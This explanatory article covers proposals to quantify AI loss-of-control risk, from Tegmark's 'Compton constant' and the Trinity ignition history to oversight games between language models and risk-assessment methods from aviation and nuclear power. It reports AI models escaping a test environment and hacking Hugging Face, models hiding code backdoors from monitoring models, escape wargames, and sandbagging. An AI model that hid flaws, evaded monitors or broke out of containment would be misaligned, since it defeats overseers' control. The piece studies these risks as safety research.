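# Safety testing of AI before release and the case for a shared measure of loss-of-control risk

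## What are AI companies being asked to measure before they release a model?

Before releasing a model, an AI company normally tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and it often publishes some of the results. In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark said it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He argued in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that companies building superintelligent AI should calculate, as a percentage, the probability that they will lose control of it.

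Tegmark is a professor and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supports the safe development of AI. He compared the calculation to one that the physicist Arthur Compton said he had made before the first nuclear test in 1945, of the chance that the bomb would set off a runaway reaction. Tegmark and three of his students therefore named the probability of losing control the "Compton constant". The paper that introduced the name, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), pointed out that other dangerous technologies already had numerical limits. It cited US ceilings of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation for nuclear reactors. It said that guarantees about the oversight of advanced AI had mostly been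 qualitative.

### The basic terms

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligent system would outdo the best mathematicians at mathematics, the best trial lawyers at law, and the best people in most other professions at their work.

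Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models were acting outside human direction, since nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but the damage was small and OpenAI could still halt its own training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a case that would come much closer to meeting both parts of the definition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) could take over the entire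 internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do (its capability) or what it tends to do (its propensity). Engels and colleagues measured a capability by asking language models to hide a backdoor in a working program, then asking other models to spot it. A backdoor is a secret flaw that makes the program produce wrong results on an input chosen by the model that hid it. A researcher could measure a propensity by giving the same models ordinary programming work and counting how often they hid a backdoor without being asked.

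Releasing a model makes it available to people outside the company, such as ChatGPT customers. Internal deployment is the company's own use of the model, which often starts earlier, for instance when engineers let it write code for its successor. The distinction matters more than it seemed to in 2025, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, too early for a check on the day of release to prevent it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the industry's earlier safety frameworks had focused on deploying finished models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*, OpenAI now also writes a safety case before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model significantly more capable.

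### Capability, tendency, safeguards and the probability of harm

Discussions of dangerous AI often fail to distinguish between what a model can do, what it tends to do, how well the safeguards around it work, and how likely harm is as a result. These can differ greatly, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a company tests two models for the ability to write backdoors. The company fails any model that produces a working backdoor in more than 30 out of 100 requests. Both models produce 20, so both pass. Customers then give each model ten million ordinary programming tasks, and human reviewers check the code.

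| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working backdoors per 100 requests (capability) | 20 | 20 |
| Unrequested attempts in ten million tasks (tendency) | 100 | 1 |
| Working backdoors to expect from those attempts | 20 | 0.2 |
| Share that the reviewers miss (safeguards) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Unnoticed backdoors to expect | 2 | 0.02 |

The two models have identical capability scores, but Model A will probably leave one or two backdoors in its customers' software and Model B will probably leave none. A company that ran only the capability test could not tell which model it had. The calculation also favors the tester by assuming that a model is as skilled when it acts unprompted as when someone asks it to act, and that it did not deliberately underperform on the test.

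Even a company that could fill in every row of the table would not know the probability of losing control. A backdoor in a video game is a nuisance, but one in the software a company uses to monitor its own AI agents might let those agents work unobserved. To estimate how likely that is to lead to a loss of control, someone has to judge how the agents would use the backdoor and whether staff would notice in time, and no row of the table helps much with those judgments.

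The backdoor experiment by Engels and colleagues also doesn't show how often a model would hide a flaw of its own accord. They had to instruct their models to deceive, which they list as a limitation, so their results only measure how well models hide and find flaws.

Companies can also mix these categories when they announce findings before a release. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August 2026 after it found that a forthcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. That finding concerns ability, but Altman's comments at the time also pointed to signs of misalignment, a tendency to act against the goals its developers intended. An outsider could not work out from either finding how likely Astra was to cause serious harm once OpenAI's safeguards were in place.

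OpenAI has since kept the categories apart more carefully. Under a plan that Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* describes, outside organisations will assess four things:

- capabilities in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement
- the most important safeguards
- serious incidents of misalignment
- the company's safety cases for training, internal deployment and release

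None of these is a probability. A safety case comes closest, because it is meant to draw the other evidence together. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines it as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence, of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration, and concedes that new and unforeseen complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A safety case may contain a percentage, but it can also conclude only that the risk is low enough, which is closer to what Tegmark objected to.

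### Testing, publishing an estimate and sharing a measure

People who want AI companies to measure risk demand that they test each model before release, publish an estimate of the risk, and use the same measure as their competitors. These demands tend to be made together, but a company can meet any one of them and ignore the rest.

Testing before release is already common. In September 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR published a summary of its independent pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US federal agency, also evaluates models that companies submit voluntarily. A developer could go through both evaluations without quantifying the risk of loss of control.

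People have also published estimates without testing anything. Engels and colleagues report that Amodei has put the probability that superintelligent AI escapes control at around 10–20%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. Both are personal judgements about a technology that did not exist when they made them. Developers' own risk reports rest on far more evidence, but each company decides what goes into them. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

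A shared measure need not oblige anyone to test or publish. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, OpenAI proposed common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. The company argued that countries cannot easily compare risks while evaluations and definitions differ. But the proposed standards would not automatically create licences, approvals or mandatory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. By contrast, six technology companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month promised to let independent outsiders check their controls, but did not settle on a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

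Tegmark asked for an estimate of the Compton constant that several companies had calculated and agreed on, which he thought would create the political will for global safety rules. It is less clear whether they were supposed to agree on the percentage or the method. The Guardian reported that he wanted a "consensus" on the constant, which sounds like the percentage. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* retold this as a call for a standardised approach, which sounds like the method. A shared method seems more useful for release decisions, because outsiders could compare the companies' percentages, which may well differ with their models and safeguards. Without a shared method, agreement on a percentage may be a coincidence.

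Tegmark's Compton constant is also a poor match for a release decision, because it concerns superintelligence. A company about to release a model needs to know the probability that this particular model, with the safeguards it actually has, will lead to a loss of control. A developer could confidently estimate one of these probabilities and have no idea about the other.

### From a pause to independent testing, 2023–2026

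Tegmark's earlier demand involved much less measurement. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in building AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. More than 33,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that no one could understand or reliably control, and they urged governments to intervene if the leading companies could not agree to pause.

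No pause followed. Six months later, in The Guardian's *AI-focused tech firms locked in ‘race to the bottom’, warns MIT professor*, Tegmark said he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. Many corporate leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause, but competition trapped them, and "no company can pause alone". The 2025 demand was more modest in one respect, because a company can calculate a percentage alone. It also fitted the Singapore Consensus, which Tegmark and other researchers, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were publishing when he made the demand. The Consensus listed better methods for measuring the impact of current and future systems among its priorities for AI safety research.

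Amodei thought the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time. He wrote in his September 2026 essay that models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so developers would have had little to study during a pause. By 2026 he supported slowing down and outside checks. In June he proposed that the US regulate frontier models as it regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical testing and audits and the power to block or reverse a release that fell short. On 12 September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and called on companies in democratic countries to establish common safety standards. Altman promised the same access that day, Financial Express reported in *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). By the end of the month the heads of both companies had said publicly that the most powerful models need regulation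 and independent testing before release.

They have said less about what result should count as a pass. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should train a model only if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). Taken literally, his rule would make a percentage pointless, since every figure above zero would fail. Regulators of aircraft and reactors, by contrast, tolerate a small rate of accidents and hold designs to it. Amodei's position is closer to theirs. He wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that developers can never bring the risks to precisely zero but can make them very small, and he listed risk assessment and testing as separate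 requirements for future legislation.

Some people who have done this testing for governments doubt that the companies' calls amount to a common standard. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, told the Associated Press that the companies intended to write their own auditing parameters and choose their own evaluators, and were not asking for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it. Andrew Strait, who had recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, said in the same article that aviation, finance and even restaurants have universal safety standards, but AI testing has none. Without such standards, two developers could each submit a model to independent testers before release and receive results that nobody can compare.

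## What is the Compton constant, and how was it calculated?

The Compton constant is the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. It is named after a calculation that Arthur Compton is supposed to have relied on in 1945. That calculation concerned a physical reaction, and the physicists who worked on it seem never to have produced a percentage. In 2025, Engels and colleagues proposed a very different calculation, which estimates such probabilities from four simple games between language models. It does produce percentages, but they describe how models would do in those games.

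### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, about eight physicists were discussing bomb designs in Berkeley, California, when Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into other elements and release a lot of energy. Teller wondered whether a bomb could heat the air enough to start this reaction, which might spread. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where scientists built the bomb, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

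J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the head of Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who studied it in much more detail. Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe's only worry that day was that a component he had helped to design would fail.

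Konopinski, Teller and Marvin set out the argument in a Los Alamos report. According to the references in Batzel's *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975), the report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, and stayed secret until 1973. So it can't have reassured anyone before the test, although it probably drew on the earlier work that Bethe described.

Reacting nuclei add energy to the hot air, while electrons in the air lose energy as radiation, which mostly escapes because air is transparent. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it, the air cools and the reaction dies out. The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". A patch of air that lost 200 units of energy for every 100 it gained would have a safety factor of 2.

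Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists made assumptions they considered extravagant and exaggerated the dangers as a general policy. They still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, which only bombs much larger than those then under consideration could have produced. Their summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, says that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". They sounded less sure at the end of the report, where they wrote that the argument's complexity and the lack of experimental data made further work highly desirable.

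In 1975, Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, reported on a recheck. Physicists had by then measured several of the relevant reactions. His laboratory assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than it really could, and simulated a 375-megaton explosion, about seven times the size of the largest bomb ever detonated. The reactions in the air stopped after producing less than 2.5% of the explosion's energy. Batzel concluded that it was "completely impossible" for the atmosphere or the sea to sustain such a reaction.

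### What Compton told Pearl Buck

The famous number comes from a 1959 article about the bomb in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. In a passage reprinted by Inside Science, Buck wrote that Compton would not have proceeded if the chances of vaporizing the earth were "more than approximately three in one million", and that the calculation gave a figure "slightly less" than that.

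Later accounts give other numbers.

| Account | Chance of ignition | Chances per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buck's article, as Inside Science quotes it | slightly less than three in one million | 3 |
| Engels and colleagues | less than three in 100,000 | 30 |
| The Guardian | slightly less than one in three million | 0.33 |

The AI paper's figure is 90 times The Guardian's, and both look like copying errors. The AI paper's figure is ten times too high, and The Guardian turned "three in one million" into "one in three million", as Horgan had done before.

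Buck's own version is also somewhat suspect. Compton set three in a million as the limit, and Nautilus reads the passage the same way. It would be a remarkable coincidence if an independent calculation had landed just below that limit. Bethe rejected the figure when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. He replied that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he added that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's.

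Bethe had sounded less certain in the 1940s. Time reported him telling the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition by atomic bombs seemed "extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946) called the public's concern about air and water "very well taken". He may have become more certain as the evidence improved, and by 1991 he was plainly tired of the rumour. But he didn't give a probability in any of these accounts. Compton may well have had a limit of three in a million in mind, but it seems much less likely that anyone calculated a probability to compare with it.

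### A safety margin is not a probability

A safety factor of 2 means that the reaction dies out every time, provided that the assumptions are right. It doesn't mean that there is a 50% chance of disaster, or any other probability. To get a probability, someone would have to estimate the chance that an assumption is wrong, that the arithmetic contains a mistake, or that the physicists overlooked a reaction. The Los Alamos report contains no such estimate. The physicists tried to make an error harmless by choosing assumptions worse than reality, and the measurements that Batzel cites suggest that they succeeded.

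To do the same for AI, researchers would need a theory of what allows an AI system to escape and what stops it, stated in quantities they could measure or at least bound. No such theory exists. Perhaps the closest in form is a mathematical model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), in which AI capability and oversight both grow as labour goes into them. In one worked example, society diverts enough labour from capability research to prevent an explosion in capability, but oversight still fails to keep pace.

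This resembles the Los Alamos calculation because it compares the growth of a danger with the growth of whatever holds it in check. But the outcome depends on how much oversight improves with extra labour and how quickly oversight research becomes harder, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* lists both as quantities that deserve measurement. Measuring them would not be enough, because nobody knows what ratio of oversight to capability would keep an AI system under control. The paper calls its use of that ratio "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment". The Los Alamos physicists also lacked measurements, but they knew from established physics that a reaction stops if it loses more energy than it gains.

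Tegmark's comparison is fair in that Compton, if Buck's account is right, chose a limit and was prepared to stop the project if the risk exceeded it. That is a sensible way to approach any irreversible experiment. But the comparison is misleading if it suggests that AI companies could do a calculation like the one at Los Alamos and have neglected to. Engels and colleagues are more careful, calling the Compton story "apocryphal" and describing their own work as a small first step.

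### Oversight as a game between two players

The paper, first released in April 2025, is about scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Many researchers hope to control superintelligent AI this way, since no human could check all of its work directly. Engels and colleagues studied how quickly such supervision gets worse as the gap in ability widens.

The researchers treated oversight as a game between two players. The overseen system, called Houdini, tries to get past its overseer, called the Guard, which is usually weaker. Every game has a winner. The researchers had language models play both roles against each other many times and recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini.

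They then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Each model received two ratings, one for its play as a Guard and one for its play as a Houdini, because a model that is good at deceiving others might be bad at catching them. The ratings predict the result of any pairing through the standard Elo formula:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Here p is the probability that the Guard wins, E_H is Houdini's rating and E_G is the Guard's. If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. The Guard wins about 24% of the time if Houdini is 200 points ahead, about 9.1% at 400 points and about 1% at 800. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to both doesn't change p.

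### From general ability to skill at oversight

Ratings in one game can't be used on their own to predict how a more capable model would do, because that model hasn't played the game yet. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for a relationship between skill at each game and general ability. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer.

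They expected the relationship between a model's general rating and its skill at a game to have three parts. A model that is too weak to understand the rules plays badly, and becoming slightly smarter doesn't help. Above some level of ability, its skill rises in a straight line with its general rating. Once it plays as well as possible, further intelligence brings no benefit. In noughts and crosses, for example, two superintelligent players would draw every time, just as two sensible adults do.

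The researchers checked this with a counting game. Two players take turns to count upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by starting with just "1", then saying four numbers when the opponent says one, three when the opponent says two, and so on. The researchers asked language models to write programs that played the game. The weakest models' programs often failed to make legal moves. Scores then rose steadily with the models' general ratings, and levelled off once models were strong enough to find the winning strategy. The results fitted the expected shape well, apart from a few models that did worse than their ratings suggested. The researchers attribute this to the ratings, since voters on Chatbot Arena may prefer a model for its style.

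The slope of the rising part matters most for oversight. A model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 100 points in the game if the slope is 1, and 200 if it is 2. If Guards have a steeper slope than Houdinis, general progress in AI helps the overseers more than the systems they oversee.

### The four games

The researchers then turned to four games that bear more directly on oversight.

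In the party game Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one secret opponent (Houdini) through discussion and votes. Models with higher general ratings played both roles better, but skill as a villager rose faster with rating than skill as the opponent.

In Debate, two models (the Houdinis) argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third (the Guard) decides who is right. The Guard can't see the source material, just as a human might be unable to check a superhuman expert's claims. Models became better judges as their general ability rose, but their skill at debating hardly changed.

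In the Backdoor Code experiment, one model (Houdini) hides a flaw in a program and another (the Guard) looks for it. More capable models produced more working backdoors, but theirs were no harder to spot than those from weak models. Houdini also lost whenever it failed to produce a working backdoor after five attempts, regardless of the Guard's skill. The scores therefore reflect programming skill at least as much as the ability to deceive.

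In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to break out, another plays the Guard that has to contain it, and a narrator judges what happens. The Guards again had the steeper slope. The researchers left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, because it often refused to play. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of ability, but a refusal to act out an escape might be useful evidence about a model's tendencies.

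Guards had the steeper slope in three of the four games, all except Backdoor Code. This is somewhat encouraging, because in those three games the odds would shift towards the Guard if the Guard and the Houdini improved at the same pace.

### Overseeing in stages

A Guard that is far weaker than Houdini will usually lose, so researchers have proposed dividing the capability gap into smaller steps. People might use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that works, they trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

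Every stage has to succeed, because a hostile model that passes one stage becomes the overseer in the next. The probability of overall success is therefore the product of the probabilities at each stage. If the Guard has a 90% chance of success at each of three stages, its chance of succeeding at all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Adding stages makes each contest easier but creates more chances to fail.

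Whether this trade is worth making depends on two gaps. The general gap is the difference in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini. The game gap is the difference between their ratings in the game itself. If both slopes are 1 and the stages are evenly spaced, the probability of success with n stages is:

p(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((game gap − general gap + general gap / n) / 400))^n

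The table applies this formula to a general gap of 400 points.

| Number of stages | Success if the game gap is 0 | Success if the game gap is 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 3.2% |

The middle column describes a game that favours the Guard. The first Guard is 400 points behind the final Houdini in general ability but plays equally well, so it would have a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. With two stages, each Guard faces a Houdini that is 200 points smarter, which leaves it with a 200-point advantage and a 76% chance of winning. The chance of winning both stages is 57.7%. Adding a third stage raises the chance of winning each stage to 82%, but the overall chance falls because the Guards must win three times.

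The right-hand column describes a game that favours neither side. With two stages, the Guard is 200 points behind in each and has a 24% chance of winning it. It has to win both, so splitting the gap lowers its overall chance of winning.

Nested oversight can therefore increase an advantage that Guards already have, but it can't create one. When the advantage is large, it can help a great deal, raising the probability of success from about 5% to about 95% in some of the cases that Engels and colleagues calculated. The best number of stages also grows with the general gap. In games that overwhelmingly favour the Guard, the formula gives two or three stages for a gap of 400 points and about nine for 1,500.

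### The results at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues presented the paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They reported the probability of success in each game for a general gap of 400 points, using the slopes they had measured and the number of stages that gave the Guard the best chance.

| Game | Overseer succeeds | Overseen system escapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
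| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, though it is much higher than the rest.

The right-hand column is 100% minus the middle one. The formula gives the probability that the Guard wins, so the Compton constant, the probability that AI escapes human control, has to be one minus that. The paper, however, says that in more realistic settings the formula's "win probability" would estimate the probability of escape. Taken literally, this would put the chance of escape in Wargames at 9.4%, when the model implies 90.6%.

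The researchers' models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points on Chatbot Arena, so the largest gap they could observe was 274 points. The results for a 400-point gap assume that the straight lines continue beyond the data and that neither side reaches the level where further intelligence stops helping. The researchers expected every game to have such a level, and found one in the counting game.

It is also unclear how a gap of 400 points relates to superintelligence, and the result is very sensitive to the size of the gap. In an even game with both slopes at 1 and a single stage, a gap of 200 points gives a 76% chance of escape, 400 points gives 91%, and 800 points gives 99%. Anyone estimating the Compton constant this way must first assume how far ahead of its overseers superintelligence will be, because the experiments can't measure that.

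### Repeated risks and the control half-life

The Compton constant covers one round of nested oversight. Companies would presumably need to repeat the process whenever they built a more capable system, and each round would bring another chance of failure. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest a second measure, the control half-life, which is the time it takes for the probability of still having control to fall to 50%.

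Suppose that a round takes place every τ years, that each has the same probability c of failure, and that any failure is permanent. The probability of still having control after t years is then (1 − c)^(t/τ). Setting this to one half gives:

half-life = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − c)

With one round a year and a 10% chance of failure in each, the half-life is about 6.6 years. After ten years the chance of still being in control would be about 35%. If companies went through a round every month with the same 10% risk, the half-life would be 6.6 months. With one round a year and a 1% risk, it would be 69 years.

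The authors conclude that how often the risk is taken matters as well as its size, and that good policy and system design might reduce the frequency considerably. This is useful even to someone who distrusts their percentages, because two companies could report the same risk per model but differ greatly in how often they take it. The formula assumes that the risk per model stays constant, but it might fall as researchers learn from earlier rounds or rise as systems become more capable.

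### Where does Tegmark's 90% come from?

Tegmark told The Guardian that he had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would become an existential threat. The article doesn't explain how he arrived at this figure, and the paper doesn't give it as its estimate of the Compton constant. The paper says its framework would provide an estimate once researchers had applied it to more realistic settings.

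The figure resembles two of the results, the 90.0% for Backdoor Code and the 90.6% for Wargames. Tegmark may have had these in mind, but that is a guess. They would be an odd basis for a general estimate, because the average across all four games is 79% and approaches 90% only without Debate. Averaging the games also makes little sense, because nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles controlling a superintelligence. An "existential threat" is also a looser idea than escape from control, since a system might pose a threat without ever escaping.

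If the figure does rest on the games, its more basic problem is that it omits the probability that a real system would try to escape. The models deceived only because the researchers told them to, so the escape rate must be multiplied by that probability to give the probability of losing control. If a real system had a 10% chance of trying, an escape rate of 90% would mean a 9% chance of losing control. If the chance of trying were close to 100%, as some researchers fear for superintelligence, the figure would hardly change. The researchers who ran the games say that training models to be adversarial would have been more realistic than prompting them, but they could not retrain the many models that were proprietary.

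They acknowledge other limits too. The games are much simpler than real oversight, and Chatbot Arena ratings measure intelligence imperfectly. The researchers tested only single stages of oversight, and calculated the results for several stages by assuming that each stage is independent of the others.

Assuming independence could make the estimate too high or too low. Each of the two stages above has a 76% chance of success, so the chance of passing both is 57.7% if they are independent. If both Guards have exactly the same blind spots, they might fail in the same cases, which would raise the chance to 76%. If the failures never coincided, it would be 52%. A real chain could do worse than any of these figures, because a stronger system might find the second stage harder to pass than the single-stage test suggested.

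The games also leave out most of what a company could do to protect itself. A Guard in Backdoor Code can only read a program and say whether it contains a flaw, whereas a company can also restrict a model's access to its systems and monitor what it does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that developers of such control techniques are applying them to AI agents as they run, but that there is "no documented case" of frontier companies using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. It adds that nobody has yet demonstrated a full safety case based on control techniques. The percentages are therefore failure rates for a method that companies may not be using, and are weak evidence about their actual safeguards.

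No one appears to have published a replication of the four games with newer models. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, and the highest-rated model they used was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026. Repeating the games with current models would at least show whether the straight lines continued. To learn about its own risk, a company would have to test its actual safeguards instead, by having its strongest models try to defeat them. Engels and colleagues recommend a version of this, and consider more realistic tests the most important next step.

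## What other methods could estimate the risk of losing control?

Researchers have proposed several ways to assess the risk of losing control that don't rely on games between language models, though only some produce a probability. The most ambitious applies techniques from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers routinely calculate the probability of accidents that have rarely or never happened. Others involve scoring a model's behaviour in tests, collecting expert judgements, or setting out an argument that a system is safe enough.

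### Numerical limits for reactors and aircraft

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US reactors, has a guideline of no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A country whose 100 reactors only just met this guideline would expect core damage about once a century. The guideline for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get to safety, is no more than one per 100,000 years. Both figures appear in the NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a guide to deciding whether owners may modify their plants.

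An owner first calculates how much the modification would raise the annual probability of core damage. The NRC will consider an increase of less than one in a million without a calculation of the plant's total risk. It will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 only if the total is below one in 10,000, and it normally won't consider larger increases. Engels and colleagues therefore cited the right number for reactors, but it is not a strict limit. The NRC calls its values indicative and keeps the lines between them "intentionally blurry" so that it can use its discretion.

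The AI paper's figure for aircraft, one fatality per 100,000 hours, doesn't match the limits that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets for the systems of large aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says that each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. That is 10,000 times lower than the AI paper's figure, but it applies to each failure condition separately and leaves out accidents with other causes, such as pilot error alone. The FAA also rejects any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, and says that a calculation is generally insufficient without engineering judgement to support it.

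The one-in-a-billion figure came from past accident rates. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s, and aircraft systems accounted for roughly 10% of them, or four per ten million hours. The new objective was less than one per ten million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could kill people, so each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or less than one per billion hours.

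### What makes these numbers possible

Aircraft engineers estimate very low failure rates by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating how often those failures would coincide. They can't confirm a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours by flying a prototype, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of two identical pumps, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as contaminated fluid, the aircraft will lose both about once in ten million hours, which is a thousand times as often, even though neither pump has become less reliable. Both regulators tell engineers to look for such common causes.

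Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) applies this reasoning to a whole plant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of broken equipment and human error that could cause it. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. Analysts give each branch a probability, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results for the paths that end in an accident.

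To do this well, analysts need failure rates for the equipment, a good understanding of how accidents unfold, and enough operating experience to correct their mistakes. The result can still be wrong. The NRC distinguishes between uncertainty about the inputs, the model, and whatever the analysis leaves out. It considers the size of the omissions difficult or even impossible to determine. One example it gives is how well an organisation performs, because analysts cannot yet explicitly calculate how this affects risk. The NRC therefore also insists on several layers of protection, in case the analysts have missed something.

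### Adapting the method to AI

An AI model can't be divided into components with known failure rates, and unlike a pump, it may develop new ways of failing that its designers never considered. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing an AI model to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The paper nevertheless turns PRA into a procedure that a developer or regulator could follow.

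The assessors begin by listing hazards. To avoid missing unfamiliar ones, they go through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and other systems, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would be possible if that item were as strong as it could plausibly be and everything else stayed the same. They look for harm caused by competence as well as by error, since a model that plans well and ignores safety rules could do more damage than one that plans badly.

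Next the assessors trace the paths from hazard to harm. Working forwards, they might consider how a model's reasoning ability could let it exploit a software flaw, which could then disrupt a power grid. Working backwards, they start from the disrupted grid and ask what would have had to happen first. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each scenario, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, for example a factor of ten wide, because there is no record of failures from which to calculate exact probabilities. They also prefer covering many hazards roughly to covering a few precisely.

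Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI and elsewhere have gone further towards exact figures, mainly for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to study.
2. Break each scenario into stages.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past attacks and expert review.
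4. Pick indicators of how much AI helps, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Estimate how those indicators change the figures for each stage.
6. Draw values at random from the estimated ranges, many times over, to get a range for the total risk.

This is possible for cyberattacks because people have been committing them for decades. Analysts have case studies and a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no equivalent catalogue. The third step is also a problem, because without AI there would be no risk of losing control of AI. The cyberattack researchers only had to estimate how much AI adds to a known risk, but anyone studying loss of control has to estimate the whole risk.

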